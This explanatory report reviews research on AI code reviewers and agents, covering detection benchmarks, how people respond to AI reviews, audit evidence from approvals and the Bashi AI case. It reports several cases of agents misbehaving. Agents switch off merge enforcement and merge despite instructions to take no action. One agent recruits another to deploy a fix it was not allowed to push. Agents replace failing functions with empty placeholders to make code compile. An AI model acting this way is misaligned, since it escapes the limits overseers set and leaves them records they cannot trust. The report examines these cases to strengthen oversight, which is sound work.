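Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review*, followed 1.02 million reviewed pull requests in 207 open-source projects from May 2022 to February 2026. They divided each project's history into three periods: before any generative AI reviewer, with language models that comment on a change, and with agents that can also explore the code and run tools. They measured speed as the number of days from opening a pull request to the final decision, per thousand changed lines. To measure quality, they counted six "review smells", which are warning signs in the review process:

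- The decision takes more than two days.
- The same reviewer handles at least half of an author's pull requests.
- The change is longer than 500 lines.
- Reviewers request changes more than three times.
- The description is empty or lacks context.
- Nobody except the author takes part.

These signs may make mistakes more likely, but they don't show how many mistakes reviewers caught.

| How projects adopted AI reviewers | Share of projects | Days per 1,000 lines, before AI | Days per 1,000 lines, with agents | Pull requests with a smell, before AI | Pull requests with a smell, with agents |
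|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradually | 46% | 8.5 | 6.0 | 83.8% | 85.8% |
| Rapidly, starting with language models | 22% | 5.4 | 5.3 | 83.6% | 88.0% |
| Rapidly, once agents arrived | 32% | 10.4 | 5.9 | 81.0% | 83.5% |

Decisions became faster in the projects that adopted AI gradually or waited for agents. The share of pull requests with a smell rose significantly only in the projects that had relied on language models early.

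The speed figures partly reflect the size of the changes. A 200-line change that takes one day counts as 5 days per thousand lines, while a 2,000-line change that takes four days counts as 2 days per thousand lines. In projects where decisions became faster, reviews involving agents also tended to cover larger changes. Size doesn't explain the whole gain, though, because agent-started reviews in these projects were less likely to last more than two days.

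The increase in smells came mainly from the rule about repeated reviewers, which flags a reviewer who handles more than half of an author's work. An AI reviewer that reads every pull request always triggers this rule, so the increase doesn't show that reviews got worse. But a gap in that one model's knowledge can affect every change in a project.

How people respond to the AI is more worrying. In 75–95% of reviews that an agent started or that involved several agents, the agent summarized the change and a person replied with one short comment. One person wrote, "I cannot reproduce the bug, but the change looks very reasonable to me", and the change was merged. Someone who had read only the agent's summary could have written the same comment, though this person may have read the diff carefully.

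### People ask questions and AI proposes fixes

*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) compares what people and AI agents write in code reviews. It uses 278,790 discussions about specific lines of code in 300 open-source projects, up to November 2025. More than 95% of the AI comments pointed out a defect or suggested an improvement. People did this too, but also asked why a change was made, discussed tests and pointed authors to the project's conventions.

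On human-written code, about 43% of people's comments contained a question, compared with 4% of AI comments. People asked questions less often about agents' code (23%), perhaps because they didn't expect a useful answer.

This difference matters for judgment calls. A question such as "Should the retry reuse the key?" leaves the decision to someone who knows what the shop wants. An AI reviewer would be more likely to call the missing key a bug and offer a corrected line. If the developer simply accepts it, the team still hasn't examined the choice, and reusing the key can lose the sale.

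Code authors adopted 16.6% of the 88,011 concrete code suggestions made by AI agents and 56.5% of the 25,673 made by people. That is about 14,600 adopted suggestions from AI agents and 14,500 from people, but authors had to sort through more than three times as many AI suggestions to find them.

The adoption rate understates how often the AI was right. Zhong and colleagues examined 383 unadopted AI suggestions that had received a reply. The suggested code was wrong in 28.7% of cases, but in 24.0% the code's author fixed the problem in a different way. Of the discussions that an AI agent started, 85–87% ended after its first comment, so the lack of a reply is poor evidence of agreement. This is another reason to be cautious about Anthropic's 1% figure.

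Discussions went through 11.8% more rounds when people reviewed agents' code, or about one more comment in every five discussions. The extra rounds don't necessarily reflect closer attention, because the count includes the agents' replies and some exchanges are about what the agent can do. In one 16-turn discussion, an agent offered to move some changes to a separate pull request and later said it couldn't create one.

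### Does an AI review help the person who reads it?

In an experiment with 29 developers, an AI review steered their attention but did not help them find more of the serious problems. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, planted problems in small Java and Python programs and analyzed 72 reviews of them. Developers worked without help in a third of the reviews, started from a GPT-4 review in another third, and started from a review that named every planted problem in the rest. The researchers had prepared this last kind of review themselves but presented it as automatically generated.

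| | No AI review | GPT-4's review | Review naming every planted problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted problems found (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Problems reported per review (average) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Different lines commented on, across all reviews | 484 | 371 | 407 |

GPT-4's reviews named 42% of the planted problems on average. Developers kept most of the issues it raised but found few other planted problems, and the additional issues they reported were mostly minor. If they had still found half of the problems GPT-4 missed, their reviews would have covered about 71% of the planted problems. Starting from an AI review also saved no time, even when that review was complete, because the developers still had to check each comment against the code.

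GPT-4 is far behind current AI reviewers, and the experiment, with 24 reviews per group, could have missed a moderate benefit. A better AI review would probably help people find more problems, as the complete one did. But people may still look mainly where the AI points, which matters most for the problems it misses. Spadini and colleagues found no such narrowing, but their participants saw only one comment, whereas GPT-4's reviews raised about nine issues and could easily have looked complete. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing people the AI review only after they submit their own comments.

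Later studies have looked at effort and speed. Zhong and colleagues cite work by Aðalsteinsson and colleagues in which AI assistance reduced reviewers' mental load and helped them understand the code. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study of 4,335 industry pull requests, in which developers acted on many of the AI comments but pull requests took longer to close on average. Neither result shows whether people catch more serious mistakes with a current AI reviewer.

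### How many bugs does an AI reviewer find alone?

In a "lights-off" software factory, AI both writes and reviews the code, with little or no human supervision. To test whether this is realistic, Yang and colleagues built a benchmark, CRBugBench, from 1,000 pull requests in 98 open-source repositories. Each pull request had introduced a bug that people later confirmed and fixed. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before the merge, and the other half surfaced afterwards. The AI reviewers could explore the repository but weren't told that there was a bug to find. A review counted as a success if it listed the bug among its five most important findings.

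The best model, Claude Opus 5, found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed. It averaged 71.9%, compared with 47.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out about five months earlier. A review took about ten minutes and cost about $3.

Finding nearly two thirds of the bugs that human reviewers missed is a strong result, but the benchmark measures only whether the AI finds the known bug. Opus 5 listed about six findings per pull request, and the success rate doesn't show how many of the findings other than the known bug were false alarms.

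Yang and colleagues also estimate that people and the AI would together catch 82.1% of the bugs. They calculated this by adding up past results, and nobody reviewed code alongside the AI. The benchmark was designed so that people had caught half of the bugs, and Opus 5 found 64.2% of the other half, which adds 32.1 percentage points. The estimate assumes that people would still find the same bugs after reading the AI's review, which is doubtful if the review steers their attention.

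AI reviewers' performance fell by up to 25.5% on 800 similar tasks from one large company's private code. Only 22.8% of the bugs in these tasks were visible in the diff, compared with 46.1% in the public repositories. In the public tasks, six leading models opened the file with the bug in 95.6% of runs but diagnosed the bug in only 56.2%.

The models also relied on the descriptions that came with the code. In a task from Selenium, a tool for testing websites, every model accepted a faulty condition because a code comment and the pull request description both described what it was supposed to do. Yang and colleagues conclude that the evidence supports skipping human review only for narrow changes where a mistake would do little harm.

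The benchmark is less useful for assessing judgment calls because it contains only bugs that the team agreed to fix. It excludes review comments if the replies showed that the team had declined the change or cleared up the concern. This is sensible for a test of bug detection, but it leaves out choices with more than one defensible answer.

### Patches that pass the tests but are wrong

AI reviewers did much worse when they had to accept or reject code that already passed its tests. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested three current Claude models on 90 patches that agents had written for Django, a framework for building websites. All 90 passed the original benchmark's tests, but the researchers used stronger tests and a later recheck to classify 55 as wrong and 35 as correct. Each model reviewed every patch at three effort settings, which control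 how much work it does before answering.

| Reviewer | Wrong patches accepted, low effort | Medium effort | High effort | Correct patches rejected, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% | 47% | 45% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 60% | 49% | 9% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 64% | 51% | 11% |

Higher effort helped, but every reviewer still accepted at least 45% of the wrong patches. If one in six incoming patches is wrong, 83.3% are correct before review, and 90.9% of those that Opus 5.5 accepts at medium effort would be correct. That makes it a useful filter, but a team that let its approval count towards a merge would still merge many wrong patches.

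These results look worse than those from CRBugBench partly because the task was stricter. A reviewer in CRBugBench succeeded if any of its top five findings was the known bug, while here it had to decide that the patch should fail.

Some of the accepted patches may also have been good enough to accept. A language model compared each wrong patch with the original bug report or feature request. For 32 of the 55, it judged that the request didn't require the behavior the failing test checked. It found a clear requirement for only six. The 32 patches resemble judgment calls, because the request left a case open and the agent handled it differently from the project's developers.

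The AI reviewers' instructions allowed them to reject a patch only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that mattered. A reviewer could therefore notice a judgment call in a patch and still accept it, so the verdicts don't show whether AI reviewers catch judgment calls.

### Code that is wrong only by convention

Zietsman (2026) came closer to testing this by planting bugs that break an industry rule but look fine as code. He gave five short functions to four AI reviewers, and each reviewed every function five times. The table shows how many of the five reviews found the bug.

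| Rule that the code breaks | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | OpenAI Codex | Gemini | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel reserves for jet and piston aircraft | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| When a "gas day" starts in the energy industry | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Which medical codes can be the main diagnosis | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| How to check a ship's identification number | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| How to calculate an electricity bill | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

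Detection ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the rule and the model. Claude had found all five bugs every time in an earlier experiment with textbook programming mistakes, such as stopping a loop one step too soon. The new bugs were harder to find because recognizing them required knowing the rule.

The fuel bug swapped the jet and piston-aircraft reserves. Claude wrote in all five reviews that the swapped values were the official ones and that the code was correct. A developer who read such a review might trust the code more than they would have without it.

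The tests show that an AI reviewer can miss the same mistake every time it checks the code. Because they are small and Zietsman chose the bugs to test his hypothesis, we can't infer from them how often AI reviewers miss such rules in ordinary work. The rules were all published somewhere. A rule in a company's internal policy would be even harder to check, because no model could have learned it in training.

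The payment retry involves both kinds of knowledge. Payment services document idempotency keys publicly, so a current AI reviewer would probably detect that the retry doesn't send one. But it can't determine whether this shop would rather lose a sale than risk a double charge unless somebody has written that down.

### When author and reviewer have the same blind spots

If a coding agent breaks a rule because its model never learned it, a reviewer built on the same model will probably miss the mistake too. Zietsman bases this argument on a general result about combining predictions. A second reviewer adds little if it misses the same mistakes as the first.

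An AI reviewer's overall detection rate can therefore be misleading. A team needs to know how often the reviewer catches the mistakes that the team's coding agent makes. In the data on 278,790 discussions, AI agents rarely started discussions about agents' code, but in 94% of the cases where they did, the agent was reviewing its own work.

A second review by the same model may also add little. Shen and colleagues had Opus 5.5 repeat 20 reviews at high effort, and none of the verdicts changed.

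A model from another company can find some bugs that other models miss. Gemini found the fuel bug every time, while the other three always missed it. But all four missed the rule about medical codes, and Yang and colleagues found no general advantage from mixing models. In their public tasks, a single GPT-5.6 Sol reviewer found 57.3% of the bugs. Three combined reviews by that model found 60.8%, and combined reviews by three different models from two companies found 59.8%.

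None of these studies directly tests whether an AI reviewer tends to miss mistakes made by the same model. Zietsman planted the bugs, so his results show that models can miss the same bugs when they review code, but not whether they tend to miss their own. A direct test would have several models write code and review both their own work and each other's, then compare how often each finds its own mistakes with how often it finds the others'.

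Teams can give their AI reviewers better information without waiting for that test. In one experiment, Zietsman found that comments in the code already stated the rules, so the reviewer only had to compare the code with the comments. He removed them to make the reviewer's task harder, but a team can add such rules to make it easier. If the repository contains the rule "No customer may pay twice for the same order", an AI reviewer can check the retry against it without guessing what the shop prefers.

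Who writes the rule matters because AI reviewers also accept incorrect comments, as the Selenium case shows. If the coding agent leaves out the key and adds a comment saying the retry is safe without it, the reviewer may treat the comment as confirmation. Someone who knows what the business wants should therefore write or approve such rules before the agent starts work.

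## What does a recorded approval prove?

An approval on GitHub proves only that someone or something with access to the reviewer's account approved one version of the code at a certain time. If a colleague approves the payment retry, the record looks the same whether she weighed the risk of a lost sale against the risk of a double charge or never opened the diff. It also looks the same if an agent approved the change through her account.

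### What the platform stores

GitHub's *REST API endpoints for pull request reviews* documents what the platform keeps about each review. These are the main fields:

| Field | For the payment retry | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Account | The colleague's login | Whether she or an agent submitted the review |
| State | Approved | Whether she had doubts or conditions |
| Revision | The exact version of the code she approved | How much of it she read |
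| Time | When she submitted the review | How long she spent on it |
| Text | A comment, or nothing | Who wrote the comment |

No field in the approval record shows who made the decision. Any program with permission to write to pull requests can submit a review, and an approval doesn't need any text. Chung and Hassan note that a 30-second "LGTM" and a thorough review leave identical traces in the data they studied.

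Auditors nevertheless rely on these records to check for separation of duties, the principle that nobody should be able to make a change and approve it alone. Companies undergoing SOC 2, a common audit of how they protect customers' data, are expected to authorize, test, approve and implement software changes in a controlled way. SOC 2 doesn't require two people for this, but many auditors will accept an approval from a second account as evidence of control, which is a sound inference only if each account represents one person.

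### Whose approvals were they?

At Bashi AI, a London startup that makes credit-analysis software, this assumption failed. The company was preparing for a SOC 2 audit because prospective clients wanted to know how it protects their confidential documents. Its technical lead, Adam Manji, examined the team's own records in *Who Approved This?*

The engineering team was Manji and two software engineers, all using coding agents. Manji ran many Claude Code sessions in parallel. Some wrote code, one coordinated the work and merged changes, and another reviewed the engineers' pull requests and submitted approvals. All the sessions used his GitHub account, which also had permission to change the repository's protection rules.

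The study covers all 786 pull requests that the team merged between 21 July and 16 October 2026. Manji links 657 of them (84%) to agents. Of these, 229 carried an explicit marker, and the other 428 came from his account, where agents opened nearly everything. To find out who had submitted approvals, he matched GitHub's records to commands in the saved transcripts of his sessions. He checked 30 of these matches by hand, and 29 were right.

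From 3 October, the merge gate for the main branch was always on. It required an approval from an account other than the author's and a passing run of the team's tests. The team merged 263 pull requests under this rule, not counting automated dependency updates, and all of them met it.

| Valid approval from | Pull request opened by | Merges |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer's account | Manji's account | 185 |
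| An engineer's account | The other engineer's account | 7 |
| Manji's account only | An engineer's account, with signs of agent work | 57 |
| Manji's account only | An engineer's account, without such signs | 14 |

An agent submitted the only valid approval in the 71 merges (27%) in the last two rows. In 57 of these, an agent had also worked on the change. GitHub's records attribute the change to an engineer and the approval to the technical lead, as if two people had done the work.

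The agents were following the intended workflow. Some of their approvals passed on a decision Manji had already made, and he left the other decisions to the reviewing agent. He didn't record which were which, so nobody can now tell which of the 71 a person decided on. By the end of the study, 43 of these changes had reached production, and Manji expects an auditor to read their approvals as his own.

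The other 192 merges don't prove human review either, because Manji had no transcripts from the engineers' computers and one engineer reported using agents to draft reviews.

The evidence comes from one small company over twelve weeks, with only two weeks of uninterrupted enforcement. Manji directed the agents, chose which incidents to record and wrote the paper with help from Claude, and no auditor has assessed the evidence. The 27% reflects how he divided the work, and another team's share could be zero or far higher. But the gap in the record doesn't depend on sample size, because GitHub has no field that distinguishes his decisions from his agents'.

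### How to test a merge from its records

Manji also wrote an algorithm that checks whether each merge had the evidence the company wanted to show an auditor. It looks at the last revision of the pull request before the merge:

1. Find approvals that accounts other than the author's submitted before the merge. Ignore any that GitHub has dismissed or that the same reviewer later replaced.
2. Check that at least one of them names the last revision.
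3. Find runs of the required test on that revision that started before the merge. If there are none, the merge fails.
4. Take the run that started last, and check that it succeeded and finished before the merge.
5. Pass the merge only if it meets both the approval condition and the test condition.

Suppose a colleague approves the payment retry at 10:00, after its tests pass. At 10:05 the agent adds a second retry, at 10:06 someone merges the change, and at 10:08 the tests pass on the new version. The merge fails the algorithm's checks for both approval and tests, because the approval was for the old version and the tests on the new version finished after the merge. A simple search would miss both problems because it would find an approval and a passing test.

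If the colleague had approved the new version and the tests had finished before the merge, it would have passed, even though the key would still be missing.

| Period and destination | Merges | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Setup, to 27 September, all branches | 391 | 103 (26%) |
| Transition, 28 September to 2 October, all branches | 59 | 41 (69%) |
| Enforced, from 3 October, main branch | 263 | 263 (100%) |
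| Enforced, from 3 October, other branches | 10 | 4 (40%) |

Missing approvals caused most failures during setup. The required test had passed before 379 of the 391 merges, but administrators could still merge without approval.

In the transition period, agents repeatedly switched enforcement off for individual merges, mostly during an emergency security fix. Eighteen merges went through without prior approval; 14 were approved afterwards and four never were. Four of the 18 also lacked a passing test. A merge script had checked a general status instead of the required test's result, and the team's log recorded those four as passing.

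The perfect score on the main branch is less impressive because GitHub was already enforcing both conditions there. The algorithm is more useful for finding merges that enforcement missed. Checking all 786 pull requests takes about a thousand automated requests to GitHub, so a team could run the check regularly. But the algorithm can't identify the problem with the 71 approvals, because it compares accounts and cannot determine who was using them.

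### Outdated and conditional approvals

An approval covers one revision, and agents can change the code again within seconds. On Bashi AI's protected branches, GitHub dismissed an approval whenever someone pushed new commits. From 28 September onward, it dismissed 106 approvals on 84 of 332 pull requests. Reviewers approved the final revision of all but one of those 84 before the merge.

The branches where agents assembled larger changes had no such protection. On 14 October, an agent merged seven pull requests from a linked chain in 58 seconds. Six of the merges relied on approvals of outdated revisions, and the tests on the new revisions hadn't started. This broke no company rule, and the combined change got a new approval and passed its tests before it reached the main branch. But an auditor reading the history would see seven merges attributed to the technical lead, six of them with approvals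 that didn't match the merged code.

A recorded approval can also leave out the reviewer's conditions. One engineer approved two agent-built changes "with one precondition", a fix for a figure that would otherwise pass as valid. GitHub counted both as full approvals, and both changes were merged through Manji's account without the fix. A reviewer who wants something fixed first should request changes instead of approving.

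Written instructions didn't reliably restrain the agents either. In August, an agent merged two pull requests despite explicit instructions to do research and take no action. Between 21 September and 8 October, the team wrote 45 standing corrections for its agents. Software fully enforced three of them and partly enforced seven. The other 35 existed only as text that an agent might not see in a later session. An AI model helped classify the corrections, and nobody independently checked the classification.

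### When did the engineers' reviews matter?

Manji asked both engineers to rate, on a five-point scale, whether they had read and understood every changed line of agents' pull requests. One answered 3 and the other 4. The first engineer has agents read the diff, run the tests and draft the review, then checks their findings and decides whether to approve. An approval from this engineer is therefore a person's decision based partly on agents' reading of the code.

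Both engineers said that review mattered when they tested a change against something outside the diff. The first ran a test five times and saw it fail three times, so the earlier CI pass had been "green by luck". The second gave the example of testing boundary values, such as the smallest and largest inputs the code should accept. Review added little when they reapproved an unchanged diff or read only the diff, "like a model would", as the second engineer put it.

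For the payment retry, a reviewer would similarly check what the payment service does with a second request that has no key, and ask the shop which risk it prefers. A reviewer who only checks an agent's findings won't do this if the agent missed the question too.

These are only two people's accounts, and both may have been reluctant to criticize the process because Manji is their manager. Still, the accounts suggest that recording what the reviewer tested would be more useful than recording only the approval.

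### Which approvals does GitHub count?

GitHub has different rules for its AI reviewer and for people who ask its coding agent to write a change.

GitHub's AI reviewer, Copilot code review, normally leaves a comment that doesn't count as an approval. Since September 2026, each of its reviews has also included an assessment of whether the pull request is ready to approve. This assessment doesn't count as an approval either, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). But administrators can now let Copilot submit approvals that count toward the required number, as a colleague's would, and can limit them to certain files. GitHub dismisses these approvals when new commits arrive. The feature is in public preview, and GitHub advises users to supplement Copilot's feedback with a human review.

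A rule that requires "one approval" may therefore no longer require a person. Some companies openly allow this. *58 percent of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*, from the cloud company Vercel, describes an agent whose approval satisfies the merge gate for low-risk changes, while high-risk changes still need a person. Vercel says this did not weaken its compliance. An auditor can at least evaluate such a policy if the record identifies the agent as the approver.

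The rule for the coding agent is stricter. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* explains that if a developer asks Copilot to write a change, her approval doesn't count toward the required number, so another reviewer has to approve it. This prevents her from having Copilot write the change under its own name and then approving it as if she were an independent reviewer.

This exclusion applies to GitHub's own agent. A team that gives another company's agent its own account should check whether the developer who launched the agent can supply the required approval. A team that uses Copilot as both author and reviewer should also check whether Copilot can approve its own work.

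### What would make an approval better evidence?

If every agent has its own account, readers of the record can tell an agent's actions from a person's. Copilot's coding agent already works this way. GitHub lists Copilot as the author of its commits and the developer who requested the work as co-author, and adds a link to the session log. The agent can't approve or merge pull requests.

Other agents may not have this restriction. On GitHub, the permission that lets an account open pull requests also lets it submit reviews, so a team has to make sure an agent's approval doesn't count. A separate identity for the agent also doesn't show who made the decision that the agent carried out.

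An agent can get around its own limits by asking another agent for help. In *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, describes a company agent that investigated incidents but couldn't deploy fixes. After a model upgrade, it asked another agent that could write code to push the fix. A human review stopped the attempt. Clinton concludes that companies should limit what agents can access and do, including which other agents they can reach, rather than rely on instructions.

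GitHub's logs for large organizations mark actions by agents and show who started them, according to GitHub's *Audit log events for agents*. Owners can view Copilot's activity for the past 180 days. Coverage was incomplete when GitHub released these controls. According to *Enterprise AI Controls & agent control plane now generally available* (2026), GitHub still planned to add fuller session records for tools that run on developers' own computers. An agent that uses a developer's login, as at Bashi AI, would probably still appear in the logs as the developer.

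**Approval by named people.** A code-owners file lists who is responsible for each part of the code, and the merge gate can require approval from one of them. If the file lists only people, an agent's approval under its own name won't satisfy the rule. For the payment retry, the file could name someone who knows the payment service.

This works only if agents can't use the code owners' accounts. If Bashi AI had named Manji as a code owner and changed nothing else, his agents' approvals would still have counted as his. Also, only people should be able to change the protection rules, or an agent could switch off the requirement. Even with both safeguards, a code owner can approve a change without reading it.

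*Who Approved This?* recommends recording, through a channel that no agent can use, who made each decision. The simplest version is an approval from an account that only a person controls. A comment such as "Approved by the technical lead" proves little if an agent could have written it.

For the retry, the person could add, "We accept the risk of a double charge because losing the sale is worse." That would be evidence that someone considered the choice, though the person might have copied the explanation from an agent without checking it.

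Bashi AI had not adopted these measures when Manji finished the paper, three days after the study ended. He planned to give the agents their own identity and disclose their approvals to the auditor. He also recommends that teams state what a person's approval means. For the engineer who uses review agents, it means that the engineer checked the agents' findings and accepted the change, not that the engineer read every line.

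## Where else can people check agents' work, and what happens after merge?

Agents can write code much faster than anyone can read it. In May 2026, Jarred Sumner had Claude agents translate Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from the programming language Zig into Rust. Bun had about 535,000 lines of Zig, and the port took 11 days with one engineer supervising. If a reviewer reads 400 lines an hour, reading 535,000 lines would take about 1,340 hours, or almost seven weeks for five people working full time. The diff was even longer, with just over a million added lines.

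### What Sumner checked instead

Sumner, who works for Anthropic, Bun's owner, relied mainly on Bun's existing tests, which make more than a million individual checks, according to *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026). The tests were in a third language, TypeScript, so they worked on the Rust version too. He merged the port once every test passed on every platform and he had confirmed that none had been skipped.

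Two AI reviewers also examined every change, with instructions to assume it was wrong. In one case they found code that compiled and looked plausible but released memory while another library was still using it. Sumner checked whether the reviewers were catching real discrepancies and read a lot of the Rust code side by side with the original.

He spent most of the 11 days watching the agents' output and correcting their instructions. For example, when he asked them to make the code compile, they began replacing faulty functions with empty placeholders. He told the AI reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph-long comment to justify it, and the placeholders stopped within hours.

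Merging the port didn't release it to Bun's users. Claude Code, which runs on Bun, switched to the Rust version in June, before Bun had a numbered release of it. Willison (2026) confirmed the switch by finding the names of 563 Rust files in his copy of Claude Code. By July, the team had fixed all 19 known regressions from the port. One was a storage limit that an agent had set far too low. The agent had marked the number as a placeholder in a code comment, but nobody followed up before the merge.

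In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026) objects that the same tests had missed many bugs in the Zig code, so they can't justify merging a million unreviewed lines. Kelley created Zig and had fallen out with Bun. "Unreviewed" is an exaggeration, but the tests did miss 19 regressions. The tests were still better evidence for a port than for new code, because they only had to show that the new program behaved like the old one. Rust's compiler also rejects many of the memory errors that the tests had missed in Zig.

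Most changes have no older version to match. The developer who wanted a payment retry had only a one-line instruction, and the agent wrote the test itself. Teams that can't read everything have three other places to put people's attention:

| Check | What it can catch | What gets past it | When the missing payment key would surface |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of the specification or plan | A wrong goal or an open choice, before any code exists | Choices that arise while the agent writes the code | Before the work starts, if someone asks what happens when a reply is lost |
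| Human approval for critical code only | Mistakes that an expert recognizes in the most important parts | Choices in code that the rules treat as routine | At the pull request, if the rules treat the change as critical |
| Testing and gradual release after merge | Failures that nobody predicted, if someone measures them | Rare harm, and harm that nobody measures | After a customer pays twice |

### Can people review the specification instead?

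A specification is usually much shorter than the code and easier to change. Users of Claude Code reject 39% of the plans they see, so people often ask for changes at this stage.

*A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (Abdo and Brom, 2026) studied a strict version of this approach. The agent first interviews the user, one question at a time, and records each decision and the options the user rejected. It then writes a specification, a plan and a list of tasks, and the user must approve each one before the next stage. An AI reviewer checks the documents against fixed lists of defects. Other agents then carry out the tasks and may change only the files each task lists.

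In the projects with surviving reviewer reports, the AI reviewer found a blocking problem in 15 of 20 documents on its first review. This suggests that plans often contain problems a reviewer can catch, but Abdo and Brom had no comparison group and ran all nine projects themselves. Five of the nine produced books or research instead of software.

The checks on the agents' actions worked less well. After each block of tasks, a coordinating agent compared the project's files with an earlier inventory and was supposed to stop if it found a change that no task had declared. It recorded such changes in 11 of 247 checks but stopped in only four, and it passed some other undeclared changes as clean. Most of the 11 came from the authors' own requests during the work or from the computing environment. The check was weak because the coordinating agent both ran it and decided whether the rule applied.

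The inventory wouldn't help with the payment retry anyway, because the agent edited only the file it was supposed to edit. The interview is more promising, because if the agent asked whether a second attempt should reuse the key, the record would contain both the answer and the rejected option. But the agent has to think of the question, and *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel et al., 2026) argues that no specification can be shown to cover everything its owners want. People often discover a requirement only when a program violates it. The paper's example is a company that realizes refunds need human approval after an agent pays out its first four-figure refund.

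Krentsel and colleagues distinguish two gaps that remain even when a mathematical proof shows that the code meets its specification. The requirement gap is between what people want and what they wrote down. The model gap is between the conditions the checks assume and real conditions. The payment retry has both, because the instruction doesn't specify whether a lost sale is worse than a double charge, and the test assumes that a failed request never reaches the payment service. Adding "no customer may pay twice" to the specification would narrow the requirement gap, but the faulty code would still pass the test.

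A written plan can also improve code review. In a worked example from Anthropic's guidance for engineering teams, an AI reviewer compares a change to an insurer's website with the approved plan. The plan requires storing data because an older system can handle only 50 requests a second, but the reviewer finds that a page requests fresh data every time it redraws. A reviewer who saw only the diff would have no reason to know about that limit.

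### Which code still needs a person?

Anthropic's Claude Code team reserves human review for changes where a mistake would do the most harm. A human owner reviews every change to the core of the product, while AI alone increasingly reviews the "outer layers", according to team member Cat Wu (Willison, 2026, *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*). Fiona Fung, who directs engineering for Claude Code, also wants people to review security-sensitive code, legal risk and questions of product sense (Fung, *Running an AI-native engineering org*).

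The team began with human review of everything and, over more than six months, dropped it for particular files once the AI reviewer was catching "100% of the issues there". When a change causes an incident, the team adds it to the test set for future versions of the reviewer.

That 100% can only include known issues, so it leaves out any judgment call that both people and the AI reviewer overlooked. Once the team stops human review of a file, it learns about the reviewer's misses mainly from incidents, and a poor choice may do harm for months without causing one. Anthropic also sells the reviewer and hasn't published the reviewer's miss rate for the outer layers. It advises other companies to give every file a human owner whose approval the merge gate requires, which is stricter than its own team's practice.

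A company that sorted its code this way would surely classify payments as critical, and the owner of that code would see the retry. But if the agent puts the retry in a general-purpose file that handles all network requests, the rules might classify that file as routine even though payments depend on it. A system that scores each change, like Meta's, could catch this if it recognized that payments depend on the file. Even if the change reaches the right person, she still has to notice the missing key.

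### What can a gradual release catch?

Teams can release a change to a small group first, watch what happens, and put it behind a feature flag, a switch that turns the new code off without another deployment. Of the three checks, only this one tests the code under real conditions, so it can expose a model gap that nobody suspected.

A partial release works poorly for catching rare problems. Suppose the shop takes 50,000 payments a day, and in 1 of every 10,000 the payment service charges the card but its reply gets lost. If the shop turns on the retry for 1% of payments, or 500 a day, one customer is charged twice about every 20 days, so a one-week trial would probably find nothing. After a full release, five customers a day would be charged twice.

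The shop also has to measure the right thing, because its charts would show fewer failed payments after the release, which looks like success. An alert for two charges on one order would reveal the problem, but anyone who thought to add it could have asked for the key in the first place. The shop could also simulate a lost reply in a test before the merge. Once the shop knows about the problem, it can use a feature flag to stop further double charges immediately, but it still has to refund the earlier ones.

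### Do more changes bring more incidents?

At Honeycomb, which sells tools for monitoring software, incidents have increased along with the number of changes. According to its *30 to 70 PRs a Day*, merges on the company's busiest weekdays rose from about 30 in early 2025 to about 74 in April 2026 as its engineers delegated more work to agents.

| | Incidents per quarter | Compared with 2024 |
|---|---|---|
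| 2024 average | 18.5 | – |
| First quarter of 2026 | 32 | 1.7 times |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 53 | 2.9 times |

Honeycomb says its merged pull requests grew about 2.5 times. Based on that figure, incidents per change were roughly 30% below the 2024 level in the first quarter and 15% above it in the second. Two quarters are too few to establish a trend, and Honeycomb doesn't separate incidents caused by agents' code from the rest. It also hired engineers and reorganized during this period.

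The figures do show why a constant risk per change isn't enough. If a company merges 2.5 times as many changes, each as safe as before, its customers and engineers face 2.5 times as many incidents. Honeycomb reports real strain on the teams that handle incidents. It has had no spectacular failure that it blames on AI, and credits barriers between components, feature flags, gradual deployment and limited access rights with keeping failures small. It now aims to make each failure easy to contain instead of holding the number of failures steady.

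### Does agents' code need more repairs?

Larger studies of public code disagree about this. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) looked for later pull requests that fixed a specific problem in a merged one. An AI model judged each possible fix, and a person who checked a sample of those it accepted confirmed about 90%. Within 30 days, 3.68% of agents' merged pull requests had received a fix, compared with 2.34% of people's. Within the same repositories, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' pull requests (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). The comparison didn't adjust for the size or difficulty of the changes.

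Two other studies found slightly fewer problems in agents' code. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) traced the lines changed in bug fixes back to the commits that introduced them, and found such commits in a slightly smaller share of agents' pull requests than of people's. In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), a census of 180 million repositories, developers reverted Claude Code's commits 32% less often than people's. When people fixed bugs, the previous change to the same file had come from an AI less often than chance would predict.

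The last result probably understates the bugs in agents' code, because it leaves out any bug that an agent fixed. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that the same agent made 69.6% of the fixes to agents' merged pull requests, while people made 27.4%. The study that traced bugs to commits identified bug fixes by keywords in commit messages, which is unreliable.

The direct search for fixes therefore seems to be the best evidence, and it suggests that agents' code needed somewhat more repairs in the first half of 2025. The agents in that study are several generations old, and newer ones may do better. None of these methods would count the missing payment key until somebody discovered it.

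### What does it mean when nobody edits the code?

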